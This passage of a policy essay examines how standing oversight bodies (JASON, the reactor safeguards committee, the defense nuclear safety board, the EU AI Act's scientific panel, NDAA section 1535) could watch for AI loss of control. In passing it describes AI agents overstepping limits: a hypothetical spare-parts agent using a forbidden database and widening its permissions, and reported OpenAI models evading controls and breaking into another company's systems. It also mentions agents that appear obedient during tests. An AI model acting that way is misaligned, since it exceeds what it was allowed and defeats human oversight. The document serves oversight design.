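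McNamara cut his briefing short. He said he had already read the report, then opened it to pages he had marked and asked questions, mainly about the barrier. He liked the barrier enough to go ahead with it, even though the scientists had told him it had about a one in twenty chance of success. Deitchman could not remember any discussion of nuclear weapons at that meeting, though he assumed McNamara had read the nuclear part too. McNamara may not have, since the barrier and nuclear studies have separate report numbers and the nuclear one came out six months after the meeting.

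JASON's members had chosen, or at least agreed to, all three subjects, and McNamara had welcomed the project. He spent his time on the subject that gave him something new to try. A study that mainly advised against something was easier to put aside, even for an official who agreed with it.

There is little evidence that the nuclear study had any effect. Deitchman returned to the Pentagon that fall, heard no more talk of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam, and inferred that the study "had the desired effect". Dyson said he did not know whether it had any effect. Weinberg never learned whether it did, or whether anyone had seriously considered using the weapons. Harold Brown, who had been the Pentagon's research chief until about that time, told Hayes that he did not recall being briefed on the study.

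Hayes also pointed out that the subject came up again on February 1, 1968, when the chairman of the Joint Chiefs asked the commander in the Pacific to look at nuclear options for relieving the besieged Marine base at Khe Sanh. Deitchman answered that nuclear weapons would have been unnecessary there, because sensors from the barrier project were already directing conventional fire. That may explain why nobody used them, but the request shows that the 1967 study had not settled the matter for military planners.

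Secrecy also hurt Dyson and Weinberg. The list of JASON's report titles was public even though the study was not, so critics in the United States and Europe could see that the two had written something about nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia, but not that they had argued against using them. Weinberg could not explain himself until the Pentagon released the text, and the Nautilus Institute waited 19 years for an answer to its request for a copy.

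### Carbon dioxide, 1977 to 1980

JASON's first climate study may be a second study that members began themselves, and there is better evidence that this one had no sponsor. In the spring of 1977, members met for two days at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Boulder, Colorado, because several had become interested in climate. Their first study "had no sponsor and arose out of the group's general interest", according to Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel (2010) in *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy*, who cite Finkbeiner's book on JASON.

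Nicolas Nierenberg was writing from the Nierenberg Foundation, and the paper defends William Nierenberg, a JASON member who worked on climate, against historians who had accused him of playing down the danger in a later report. That defense calls for caution, but it does not depend on who had the idea in 1977, so there is little reason to doubt the paper on this point.

In her 2011 article, however, Finkbeiner lists early climate models among the subjects that JASON studied for new sponsors, which by then included the Central Intelligence Agency, NASA and the Department of Energy. Both accounts can be right if the members began on their own and a sponsor appeared afterward. By the summer of 1980, JASON was certainly doing something closer to ordinary advisory work. It reviewed the Energy Department's carbon dioxide program and recommended what to measure next. So the first study seems to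 have been JASON's own idea, and the later review at least served the department's needs, whoever first suggested it.

The members built a simple climate model and concluded that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by 2 to 3°C, and the poles by about 10°C. They thought the uncertainties were still too great to justify far-reaching action. Many climate scientists were unimpressed by this "little physics project" from outsiders and thought the model too simple. This is a risk when a group chooses its own topics, because it can easily choose one that others know more about.

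Even so, the study's effects are much easier to trace than those of the nuclear one. In 1979 its lead author, the geophysicist Gordon MacDonald, argued in the *Washington Post* against subsidies for synthetic fuel, which would have produced more carbon dioxide than ordinary fossil fuels. Senator Abraham Ribicoff read the article and asked the National Academy of Sciences for guidance. The Academy quickly produced a study led by the meteorologist Jule Charney. Congress called for a comprehensive Academy study in 1980, largely because of these two reports.

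MacDonald's campaign helped, and so did an energy crisis that had made fuel policy urgent. But he could discuss the subject in a newspaper because JASON's climate reports were not classified, while the members in 1966 could make their case only to the officials they briefed.

JASON also returned to the climate question, which it could not do for AI after 2017 without a new request. In 1980 its members still saw no need for large-scale government action within five to ten years, but they wanted new measurements to start at once because detecting a change in climate requires an earlier baseline.

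### Billable hours

For its first decade, JASON worked for ARPA. It then took on other customers, including the US Navy. This made it less dependent on any one agency, but it also meant that more of its funding was for answering a customer's specific question.

By 2011, five to ten government sponsors were sending JASON questions each summer. JASON wanted well-defined, specific, answerable and useful questions, and it avoided policy. Gerald Joyce, the biochemist who was about to become its head, planned to list the members' areas of expertise and ask regular sponsors which they needed most. "We operate on billable hours," he told Finkbeiner, "and our budget is the sum of what we're doing."

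Under a budget like that, a member's own question takes time from paid work and brings in no money. JASON was receiving more requests than it could accept, so it could turn down a dull or badly framed question. It could also discuss the wording with sponsors, and Joyce described working with them "to find the right study". These freedoms are useful, but they cover only questions that a sponsor has already thought of or can be persuaded to ask.

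JASON remained very independent in its answers. Its advice led the Pentagon to end a project for an electric gun that would fit on a tank, and one sponsor said that giving JASON an unworkable technology was like "throwing raw meat to a lion". Finkbeiner's title calls JASON the world's most independent defense science advisers, which fairly describes its conclusions and membership but is much less accurate about its agenda.

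### The break with DARPA

Around 2002, DARPA told JASON to admit three people. JASON replied that it chose its own members and that the three did not meet its standards. DARPA then pointed out that it supplied nearly half of JASON's budget and that other agencies' money reached the group through DARPA's contract. JASON would lose both if it did not admit the three.

JASON refused, and the relationship ended. JASON would have shut down if people in the defense hierarchy had not started phoning and emailing each other. The Secretary of Defense's office asked a more senior research official to see whether JASON was worth keeping. He decided it was and gave it a new contract channel and new funding.

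JASON gave up a great deal of money to keep control of its membership, and it survived because another official in the same department rescued it. Finkbeiner took the episode as proof of JASON's independence, since a government that wants honest advice needs an adviser "independent enough to divorce you". But a group with fewer admirers might not have survived the same choice.

### The cancellation of 2019

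By 2019 JASON depended on a more elaborate contract. MITRE, a corporation that does research for the government, ran the group under an umbrella agreement with the Pentagon. Any federal agency could request a study by placing a task order under that agreement, according to an official quoted in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019).

The agreement was due to expire on March 31. The Pentagon had been seeking bids for a five-year replacement since November, but on March 28 it canceled the competition and offered one contract for a single study, which would have left other agencies with no way to order work. The public found out on April 9, when Representative Jim Cooper raised the matter at a hearing.

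Michael Griffin, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, had made the decision, and his office would not discuss it. Aftergood saw it as part of a wider move against independent advice and noted that the Navy had recently ended its own research advisory committee. The official he quoted did not know the reason. These accounts don't link the cancellation to a particular finding, so it is weak evidence that the Pentagon was punishing JASON. It does show how exposed the group was, because one office could withdraw a contract that several other agencies relied on, three days before it ran out.

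The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons, already had JASON studies under way. Within weeks it moved to take over the contract, rescuing JASON again, this time because the agency needed answers to its own questions. Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year* describes a $5 million deal, awarded in June 2019, for three studies, including one on how the plutonium cores of warheads age. NNSA later extended the deal for up to a year while the Pentagon worked to restore the old arrangement.

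### What section 222 protects

Congress responded with section 222 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020, which directed the Pentagon to engage JASON "on an ongoing basis" on science, technology and national security, including "methods to defeat existential and technologically-amplified threats", the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported in December 2020. Loss of control of AI would fit easily under that heading.

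Lawmakers also wanted the umbrella arrangement back. In Congress's *Conference report to Accompany S. 1790*, negotiators said they expected one agreement that could cover many studies and be used by other federal agencies, like JASON's earlier contracts. The House had proposed moving responsibility from the office that canceled the contract to the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment. When the Pentagon announced a new award in 2021, it named the acquisition office.

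In these passages Congress told the department to keep JASON available but did not say who should choose the questions. Under the arrangement Congress asked for, agencies chose them. An official could fully meet the requirement for an "ongoing" engagement by ordering studies of satellites and pulsed power every year and never asking about AI.

Despite the directive, the Pentagon requested no money for JASON in its next budget. The House added $3 million for overhead, and the final bill authorized it. That money would help keep the group running, but it would not fund studies of questions the members chose themselves.

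The 2021 contract again went to MITRE, the only bidder, with a ceiling of about $47 million. According to the award notice, reproduced in Defense Daily, the contract was a way to place "individual task orders for studies," and the government would commit no funds at the time of the award. Money would arrive only as agencies placed orders, whereas under the ARPA arrangement it had arrived before the study questions were chosen.

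### Before and after August 27, 2026

Federal procurement records show that the contract was ending in 2026 while demand for studies was still strong. On March 10 the Department of War announced that it needed to raise the contract's ceiling, according to GovContractFinder's *Justification and Approval for Department of War's JASON Program* (2026). Orders had reached about $52 million, according to HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010*, a commercial copy of the federal contract record. The department had also moved the deadline for new orders from March 31 to August 27.

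In May the department began looking for an organization to run JASON after that date. In its notice, it described JASON as having about 70 scholars and asked interested organizations to reply by June 4 (HigherGov, *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*). It intended to consider only government-funded research centers and university-run centers affiliated with the government, saying it needed unbiased research.

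No public notice of a successor award has come to light, so it is unclear whether agencies can still order new studies. JASON itself probably did not shut down in August. Another record, HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010-HQ003426FE078* (2026), shows an order to MITRE for program support worth up to $7.0 million, running from March 1, 2026 to February 28, 2027. Work under an existing order can normally continue after the deadline for new ones. The support order is good evidence that the department planned to keep the group together through the winter, but it does not prove that a new umbrella contract exists.

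### What members can still begin

None of these public notices provides for a study that members start themselves. The May notice comes closest, because it lists "preparing and submitting proposals for government-sponsored research topics" among the contractor's duties. A proposal could respond to an agency's request or suggest a member's idea that the agency had not thought of. Either way, an agency would have to sponsor the topic before work began.

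The program-support order looks a little like the old block money, since it covers a year and is not tied to one question. But the duties in the May notice are travel, security, computing, secure rooms and at least four meetings a year. Members could think of a new question at one of those meetings and discuss it with an official, but the listed duties do not include paying them to spend the summer answering it.

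If the board member who noticed the spare-parts agent using a forbidden database had belonged to JASON in 1966, she could have raised the matter at the spring meeting, found three colleagues who shared her concern and started work in July with ARPA funding. Someone at the Pentagon would still have had to authorize her access to the logs. In 2026 she would need a sponsor to commission the study before she could start.

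Unlike a member of the department's science board, she could try NNSA or an intelligence agency if the under secretary turned her down, at least while an umbrella contract was open to every agency. Either might want to know whether AI agents tend to widen their own permissions, and could pay for a study of that general question. But the logs would still belong to the logistics command, which could decide that she didn't need to see them for another agency's study.

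## Standing legal mandates to watch for danger

Congress can pass a law that creates an advisory body, assigns it a hazard to monitor and requires it to report. The body then doesn't need an official to sponsor each study, and its members can cite the law when someone questions their need to see records.

Two American bodies have standing legal mandates to watch for nuclear dangers. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviews civilian power reactors, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees the plants that make and maintain nuclear weapons. The European Union's AI Act created a third such body, a scientific panel that can alert regulators to a dangerous AI model.

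### How the reactor committee got its mandate

After the Second World War, the Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power and regulated it. In 1947 it formed a safety committee under the physicist Edward Teller, who later described the committee as "about as popular—and also as necessary—as a traffic cop". A merger in 1953 produced the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. At first, this committee was an ordinary advisory body, and the commission could keep its reports private.

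*Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026) traces the committee's legal mandate to one application. In January 1956 a group of utilities asked to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan. The committee told the commission privately that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. One commissioner, Thomas Murray, passed this conclusion to the congressional committee that oversaw atomic energy. When its members demanded the report, the commission offered it only if they kept it confidential, and they refused. The commission also refused to give the report to Michigan's governor. In August it voted three to one, with Murray dissenting, to give the utilities a conditional construction permit.

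Until 1957, the committee's members could give unwelcome advice, but the commission decided who could read it. That year Congress made the committee a statutory body, required it to review every application for a commercial nuclear plant, and made its reports public. The commission had objected that publicity might discourage candid advice, but congressional staff thought it unreasonable to assume that members would change their findings because outsiders could read them.

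### What the committee must review and what it may review

Section 182b of the Atomic Energy Act, which appears in the U.S. Code under *License applications*, sets out the committee's mandatory reviews. The committee "shall review each application" for a permit to build or a license to operate a commercial power reactor or certain testing facilities. Its report becomes part of the public record, except for any classified parts. Since 1962, the committee has reviewed changes to an existing permit or license only when the commission refers them.

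A second passage, section 29, is broader. It appears in the U.S. Code as *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards; composition; tenure; duties; compensation*, and it requires the committee to review safety studies and applications "referred to it" and also to advise on "the hazards of proposed or existing reactor facilities". The words about referral do not apply to the second duty, so a committee that noticed a danger at a running plant could argue that the law obliged it to speak up. But a duty to advise is not quite the same as a right to investigate, and Congress did not expressly let the committee open a study.

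The explicit power to start a review comes only from regulation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Panels, Boards, and Committees*, the committee may decide "on its own initiative" to look into a safety question at a nuclear facility or a particular generic matter, meaning a problem that could affect many plants, such as a common type of valve that sticks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can remove this provision without going to Congress.

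Another regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Participation by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, lets the committee recommend that the commission write a new safety rule. The commission must reply in writing within 90 days and give its reasons if it declines or delays. It then publishes the recommendation and its reply. Under a similar rule, the under secretary in the spare-parts example could have turned down the member's note but would have had to answer it.

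The committee gained its role in rulemaking in 1981, two years after the accident at Three Mile Island. Reformers at the time also wanted to strengthen it by ending its compulsory reviews, according to an NRC account. A committee that must review every application has less time for dangers it notices itself. Congress never ended the compulsory reviews, but in 1998 it repealed a 1977 requirement that the committee study reactor safety research and report to Congress every year.

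The committee's funding isn't tied to individual questions. In fiscal year 2023, the NRC covered the committee's $5.4 million in costs from its own budget. The committee had 12 part-time members and the equivalent of 23 full-time staff, and it produced 22 reports. By its count, the NRC had adopted or would adopt about 85 percent of that year's recommendations in full and the rest in part. That is a good record, but the committee was assessing its own work, and the count gives a small correction the same weight as a major warning.

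For military reactors, the committee works much more like an ordinary advisory board. It reviewed naval reactor designs when the Department of Energy requested and paid for the reviews, according to an NRC page from April 2024.

### The executive order of May 2025

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on reforming the NRC. Section 4(b) ordered cuts to the staff and functions of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), down to "the minimum necessary to fulfill ACRS's statutory obligations" (White House, 2025). The committee's licensing reviews were to focus on issues that were "truly novel or noteworthy". The order therefore exposed work that the commission had allowed but Congress had not required.

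The NRC's web page *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* shows the effect. In April 2024, it listed starting reviews as one of the committee's four main purposes. By January 2026, that purpose was gone. The new version quotes the committee's statutory duty to advise on "proposed or existing" reactors, but its summary of the minimum functions includes only reviews of new reactors and proposed safety standards, leaving out existing reactors.

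The committee still handled questions about operating plants, but only those the commission sent it. According to the NRC's *ACRS Full Committee and Subcommittee Structure* (2026), the two in January were the restart of the Palisades plant in Michigan and a set of unusually ambitious increases in reactor power. If the commission must refer a problem first, the committee has no formal way to raise one that the commission has missed.

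The mandatory reviews continued in a narrower form. In October 2026 the commission's staff finished evaluating four gas-cooled reactors planned for a chemical site in Texas. The NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026) states that the committee had reviewed only the "unique, novel, and noteworthy topics". The committee seems to have kept some say over what counts as novel. The NRC's *July 2026 Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) Full Committee Meeting* (2026) records it making its own decisions, under the order's direction, about the review of technical reports and draft guidance.

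In November 2026 the commission moved to change the regulations too. According to Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, the new rule would end reviews that the committee starts without the commission's approval, and the 90-day reply is among the powers it would cut back. Gayed writes for investors and welcomes the change. The rule would take effect on February 1, 2027, unless significant adverse comments by December 17 force the commission to withdraw it.

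Much of the rule concerns routine work. It ends automatic committee review of license renewals, which would save an estimated 87.5 hours of review on each of the 85 renewals the commission expects. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the rule in the commission's announcement, which Newsroom America reprinted as *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The commission appoints the committee's members, so Halnon may not have felt free to object. He may also have sincerely believed that his colleagues had more important work than rechecking familiar plants.

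Bowen and colleagues, one of whom used to chair the NRC, take a middle view. They found that committee reviews took up about 3 to 11 percent of the time needed to license new reactors. They would let the committee skip designs it had already examined, but they want the committee rather than the commissioners to decide what to skip, because commissioners would probably rely on their technical staff, who "might prefer to avoid any examination of their analysis". A Pentagon sponsor who chooses a science board's questions has the same conflict of interest.

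A statute is harder to change than a regulation, but Congress can change it. In July 2026, Democrats were objecting to a bill that would limit the committee's reviews of new reactors (Patteson, 2026, *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*).

### A safety board inside the weapons program

The Department of Energy operates its nuclear weapons plants and also regulates their safety. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 because of growing concern about how well the department protected workers and the public, according to *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026). The board is a separate agency with its own technical staff, and it gives the Secretary of Energy independent analysis, advice and recommendations.

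Congress gave this board a much clearer right to start work on its own than it gave the reactor committee. The board must investigate any event or practice at a defense nuclear facility that the board determines has harmed, or may harm, public health and safety, and it needs no referral to do so. The Secretary must cooperate and give the board access to facilities, staff and records. The department narrowed that access in a 2018 order, and Congress responded with stronger access language in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020.

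The law also sets a timetable for the board's formal recommendations:

- The board sends the Secretary a draft and allows 30 days for comments.
- It publishes the final recommendation, and the Secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it publicly, in whole or in part. The board can grant up to 45 more.
- If the Secretary rejects any of it, the board has 30 days to reaffirm or revise its advice. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, publish the reasons and report them to Congress.
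- If the Secretary accepts, the department has 90 days to produce a plan for carrying out the advice, with a possible extension of 45 days.

Classified information stays out of the published versions. If the board finds an imminent or severe threat, its recommendation goes to the President.

An early case shows how the process works, though it predates the draft stage. When the Cold War ended, the department stopped producing material for weapons and left much of it at whatever stage of production it had reached. In April 1994 the board's staff issued a technical report on the safety of plutonium storage at the department's main sites. On May 26 the board warned in Recommendation 94-1 that some of these materials could become an imminent hazard within two or three years. Tanks at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina held tens of thousands of gallons of radioactive solutions. At Hanford,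 in Washington State, spent fuel was corroding in a pool near the Columbia River that had leaked before.

Secretary Hazel O'Leary accepted the recommendation on August 31, and the department delivered its plan the following February. The work then fell behind. The law required the Secretary to respond publicly within months, but it could not make the department finish on time. In January 2000, six years after the earlier recommendation, the board issued another about stabilizing the same kinds of material, and it could do so without asking anyone for a new assignment.

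Exchange Monitor noted in 2025 that the department doesn't have to follow the board's recommendations, and by then the board was losing its ability to make them.

The DNFSB has five seats and needs three members for a quorum, the minimum for formal action. In January 2025 its former chair, Joyce Connery, retired, leaving two members, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). Acting chairman Thomas Summers finished his second term on October 18. That left only Patricia Lee, whose term runs until October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). DNFSB's *Press Releases* showed no new member as of April 2026.

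Government auditors had warned that a board with no quorum for a year "would essentially be able to offer only nonbinding advice", The Spokesman-Review reported. That year ended in January 2026. The board's advice was never binding, so the practical loss is presumably the Secretary's duty to reply publicly. Lee and the staff can write to the Secretary, but a letter does not trigger the 45-day deadline for a reply.

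The staff still have some power. Before he left, Summers authorized senior officials to require reports from the department, according to Exchange Monitor. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reported that the board's evaluations were also due to continue, including one of safety at the Los Alamos plutonium facility.

The board has become this weak without anyone repealing its mandate. The president nominates members and the Senate confirms them, and a seat stays empty if either does nothing. The board hasn't had all five members since before the COVID-19 pandemic, and it announced an earlier loss of quorum in October 2023. Congress made vacancies more likely with the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020, which in most cases stops members from staying on after their terms, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). These facts suggest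 neglect under several administrations more than a plan to silence the board, but the result is much the same for anyone who needs a formal recommendation.

### Europe's power to send an alert

The EU wrote its mandate specifically for AI. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and underlie products such as chatbots. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these models. According to the Commission, it recruited 60 independent experts for a scientific panel whose main responsibilities include alerting the office to systemic risks. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, dates their appointment to June 1, 2026.

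Article 90 of the Act lets the panel send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for posing systemic risk. Companies whose models meet those conditions have extra duties. The conditions concern models at least as capable as the most advanced ones, and the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

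Loss of control fits within the first ground. The Act's preamble lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that deserve attention. The requirement that the risk be concrete and identifiable is harder to meet. A general argument that advanced models might deceive their users would probably not meet it. Records of a particular model getting around its controls, as OpenAI's models did in July, would make a much better case. The panel needs only a reason to suspect the risk, so it would not have to prove that the model was misaligned.

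An alert must name a contact at the company, set out the facts and the panel's reasons, and include anything else the panel considers relevant, such as information it gathered on its own initiative. That wording implies that members may look for evidence without waiting for a request. They can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company, but the Commission decides whether to do so.

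The European Commission's *Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires a majority of the panel's members to approve each alert, which means at least 31 votes on a panel of 60. This makes a frivolous alert unlikely, but it could also delay an urgent one, because a specialist who understands a worrying result would have to persuade 30 colleagues, many of whom may work on other subjects.

The Commission has only a weak duty to respond to an alert. It "may" use its powers to demand documents, evaluate the model or require the company to reduce the risk, and in serious cases it can restrict the model or take it off the market. It must tell a board of national representatives about any measures it takes, but the Act sets no deadline for giving the panel a reasoned reply. The Energy Secretary is less free to ignore advice than the Commission, even though the Commission has far more power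 over the companies it regulates.

The panel is not known to have sent an alert. This is weak evidence that it hasn't, because the Act does not require it to publish one. The panel had also existed for only six months by the start of December 2026, so even if it had sent no alerts, that would be little evidence about whether the power works.

The Act mostly does not cover military AI. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether the user is a government or a company. It also preserves member states' responsibility for national security. Because the exclusion is limited to systems "exclusively" for these purposes, the Act still covers a model that a company sells to European businesses, even if an army uses it too. The panel could therefore send an alert based on what the model did in civilian use, and the company might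 then fix the version it sells to armies as well. But the panel would have no clear right to see how an army's own system behaved on a classified network, which is where the most serious evidence might be.

### A duty, a permission and an alarm

If the board in the spare-parts example had a duty like the reactor committee's, the law would require it to review each AI agent before the department put it to use. The board member wouldn't need to persuade anyone that the question deserved a study. If the department skipped the review, Congress or a reporter could see that a required report was missing.

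But a duty like this needs an event to trigger it. A utility must apply before it builds a reactor, and that application triggers the review. The Pentagon has no comparable license for AI agents, and a supplier could change the underlying model several times a year. Reviewing every update would soon make the board as busy with routine cases as the reactor committee was with renewals. But if only the first version needed a review, the agent might learn to widen its permissions in a later version that no one had to examine.

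Permission to start reviews would suit her better, because she could act on an odd log entry even if the department wasn't about to buy anything. But the board could legally leave that permission unused, so an official who wants to cut the board back to its legal minimum can start with these reviews.

The nuclear facilities board's law combines the strengths of the other two models, because members must investigate but also judge which events call for it. A department head can't lawfully cancel that duty by memo, and a member who wants a study can tell her colleagues that the law requires one. This is probably the best of the three models for loss of control, provided that someone fills the seats.

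The European alert would help the member once she had the logs, because she could use it to put her evidence in front of a regulator without waiting for a year-long study. If she had only a suspicion, the power to send an alert would not pay for an investigation or get her the records from a military command.

### Can a board watch for a danger without settled standards?

One could object that nuclear safety is a poor model for AI. Engineers know how thick a reactor vessel must be and how much cooling it needs, so a safety board can compare a plant with a standard, but no agreed test shows that an AI agent will stay under control. A board's warning about an agent might be little more than its members' opinions, and a department could easily find other experts who disagreed. JASON confidently dismissed existential threats from AI in 2017, which shows that distinguished scientists can judge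 this subject badly.

However, the reactor committee began before most nuclear standards existed. In the Michigan case of 1956, it had no established way to judge a large sodium-cooled reactor. It reported that no one yet had enough information to be sure the reactor was safe, and recommended that the commission expand its experiments to find out. In 1959 the committee examined another new type, cooled by an organic liquid, at Piqua, Ohio. It said it could not consider the project free of undue public hazard without a stronger containment system, and the applicant agreed to add one.

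The committee also helped bring about standards for emergency planning. In 1966 it reported that such planning had received too little attention, and the government eventually set minimum requirements. Some basic questions were still open in 1972, more than a decade after companies began running commercial reactors. The NRC's *ACRS 1972 Letter Reports* include one on the status of unresolved generic problems and another on what to require of emergency cooling systems, which are supposed to stop a reactor's fuel from melting when it loses its normal coolant.

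When the committee collected its letters of advice in 1985, it admitted that a few "may have been unwise, and better forgotten or rescinded", according to a copy on the NRC's website. A body that works ahead of the standards will make some mistakes. It can limit the damage by publishing its reasoning, where secrecy rules allow, and by revisiting a subject when the evidence changes.

History resolves only part of the objection, because the early reactor advisers had well-tested physics. They could calculate how much heat a core would produce after a shutdown and estimate how far radioactive material might spread. AI researchers have no comparable way to calculate what a large model will do in an untested situation. A loss-of-control board would therefore have more trouble judging how much safety was enough, and its estimates of the chance of disaster would be less reliable.

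Such a board could still answer many narrower questions. Its staff could check whether an agent can reach networks it is supposed to be cut off from, or measure how long operators need to shut it down. They could compare the agent's delivery log with what arrived at the bases. OpenAI, for example, wrongly believed that its research model could not reach the live internet, and someone could have shown the error without a general theory of misaligned AI.

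A harder problem is that a board without standards could find the information insufficient every time, and officials would soon stop listening. The commission was wrong to keep the committee's report from the public, but its 1956 permit offers a possible model. It let the utilities start building the reactor but required them to resolve the safety questions before operating it. A defense board could also give conditional advice. It might recommend that the logistics command keep using the spare-parts agent with its present permissions, and grant new ones only after the staff had run deliveries for a week with the agent switched off.

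## Studies ordered by Congress

Congress often orders one-off studies from the Pentagon but seldom creates a permanent board to watch for a danger. It required 500 reports from the department in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020, according to government auditors' figures that Rogelberg (2026) cites in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*.

In a congressionally directed study, Congress uses a law or a committee report to order an agency to examine a question or to pay someone else to do it. It can do this even if the agency dislikes the question. If the under secretary in the spare-parts example ignored the board member's note, Congress could order her department to report on whether its AI agents stay within their permissions.

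### How a question gets into the defense bill

Congress puts most of these orders in the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets Pentagon policy. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold call it one of the few bills that Congress treats as "must-pass" (*The NDAA*, 2026). A small proposal that would fail as a separate bill can therefore become law as part of it.

A proposal for a study usually starts with a member of Congress, who introduces a short bill or gives the armed services committee a page of text. Outside groups supply many of the ideas. In March 2026, With Honor Action (2026), which works with military veterans in Congress, asked senators to submit 20 provisions for the next defense bill, two of them on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The House and Senate then write separate versions of the bill, and negotiators merge them. Negotiators can drop a provision without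 a public vote. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, takes credit in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* for helping one AI provision survive the negotiations.

Once the president signs the bill, the department gives the question to one of its own offices or hires an outside organization. The report goes back to the committees that oversee the department.

An order for a study may appear in the law itself or only in the report that a committee publishes with its bill. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman's Mark* contains more than 400 pages of bill language, followed by about 30 pages of "directive report language". The directives have no legal force, but agencies usually obey them because the same committee will write next year's bill. Negotiators used this kind of nonbinding language to ask for JASON's umbrella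 contract alongside section 222.

A directive is much easier to obtain than a binding order, since a chairman can add a paragraph without getting the other chamber to agree. But later officials can also forget a directive more easily. Even a binding order depends on Congress to enforce it, because a department that misses a deadline will probably have to answer to a committee rather than a judge.

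### What Senator Rounds proposed and what Congress passed

*S. 2604* (2025), which Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota introduced on July 31, 2025, would have required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on AGI. That December, negotiators put a revised version into the defense act for fiscal year 2026, and it became law on December 18 as section 1535. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the copy in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, has the same chairs and deadlines as the Rounds bill and almost the same list of members, but the committee's duties differ more.

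| | Rounds's bill | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AGI, with a definition | Advanced AI, including AGI, which it leaves undefined |
| Policy on risk | None | A policy for evaluating, adopting and governing future systems and reducing their risks |
| Guardrails | Ethical and policy | Ethical, policy and technical |
| Human override | Not mentioned | The committee must assess it |
| Effects on the department | "Military applications and implications" of AGI | Effects of building advanced AI into military networks, including on commanders |
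| Meetings | No schedule | At least one every three months |

The Rounds bill was mostly about getting AGI before an adversary did and paying for it. Its only reference to restraint was a line about "ethical and policy guardrails" in a strategy for adoption. Most of section 1535's material on loss of control was added after July, though the two texts don't show who added it.

The most useful addition is the duty to assess the "capability for humans to override artificial intelligence" through technical, policy or other controls. A committee that took this duty seriously would ask whether an override still works after an agent has copied its task to another server or learned to look obedient during tests. But a committee could also comply by only describing the off switch. The section never mentions "loss of control" or an AI system that resists correction.

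The duty to study how advanced AI would affect military networks may be just as important. It gives the committee a reason to ask whether a command that had reorganized around an AI agent could still work without it. The Defense Science Board's 2023 request on generative AI did not cover that question.

Two phrases narrow the other duties. The policy on reducing risk applies only to systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, so it doesn't cover an agent already in use. The guardrails must preserve appropriate human decision-making only "to the extent practical". The specific danger they must prevent is misuse, but a misaligned agent could do a lot of damage without anyone misusing it.

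Section 1535 therefore allows but does not require a serious study of loss of control. It still improves on the 2023 request because it includes the word "override", which the study must address at least briefly.

### Eighteen months from bill to report

Congress took four and a half months to turn the Rounds bill into law. The department then had until April 1, 2026 to form the committee, and the Deputy Secretary has until January 31, 2027 to send Congress the committee's findings. A report sent on that deadline would arrive 18 months after Rounds introduced the bill.

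Eighteen months is a long time for a study of AI, though it would be reasonable for a study of shipyards. In those 18 months, the Pentagon set a target of fielding new models within 30 days of their release, and OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. The committee's duties are broad enough that it can consider such events. But a commander who wanted advice in the summer of 2026 on whether to trust an AI agent would not have had the committee's advice in time.

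The public record doesn't show whether the committee exists. As of June 30, 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the department had formed it or that it had met, and no later announcement has settled either question. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that the department neglected the task, because the law doesn't require it to announce either event. FACA's rules on public meetings don't apply to a committee made up entirely of federal officials, so this one could have met without public notice. In early December, the report was due in eight weeks.

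On March 3, 2026, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana asked Secretary Hegseth in a letter for a staff briefing within 60 days on plans for the committee. In the letter, included in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), he suggests six areas of focus. One is whether AI systems could become so good at AI research that their abilities grow very quickly, and whether that would give one country a lasting lead. Most of the others concern China's laboratories, officials and hidden data centers. None of the six covers whether the Pentagon could lose control of its own systems.

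Banks's letter may influence the committee more than the statute does, since officials tend to answer the lawmaker who is asking. A member can also act quickly when a briefing is enough. Banks asked for an answer in 60 days and didn't need anyone's vote.

### Officials who report on themselves

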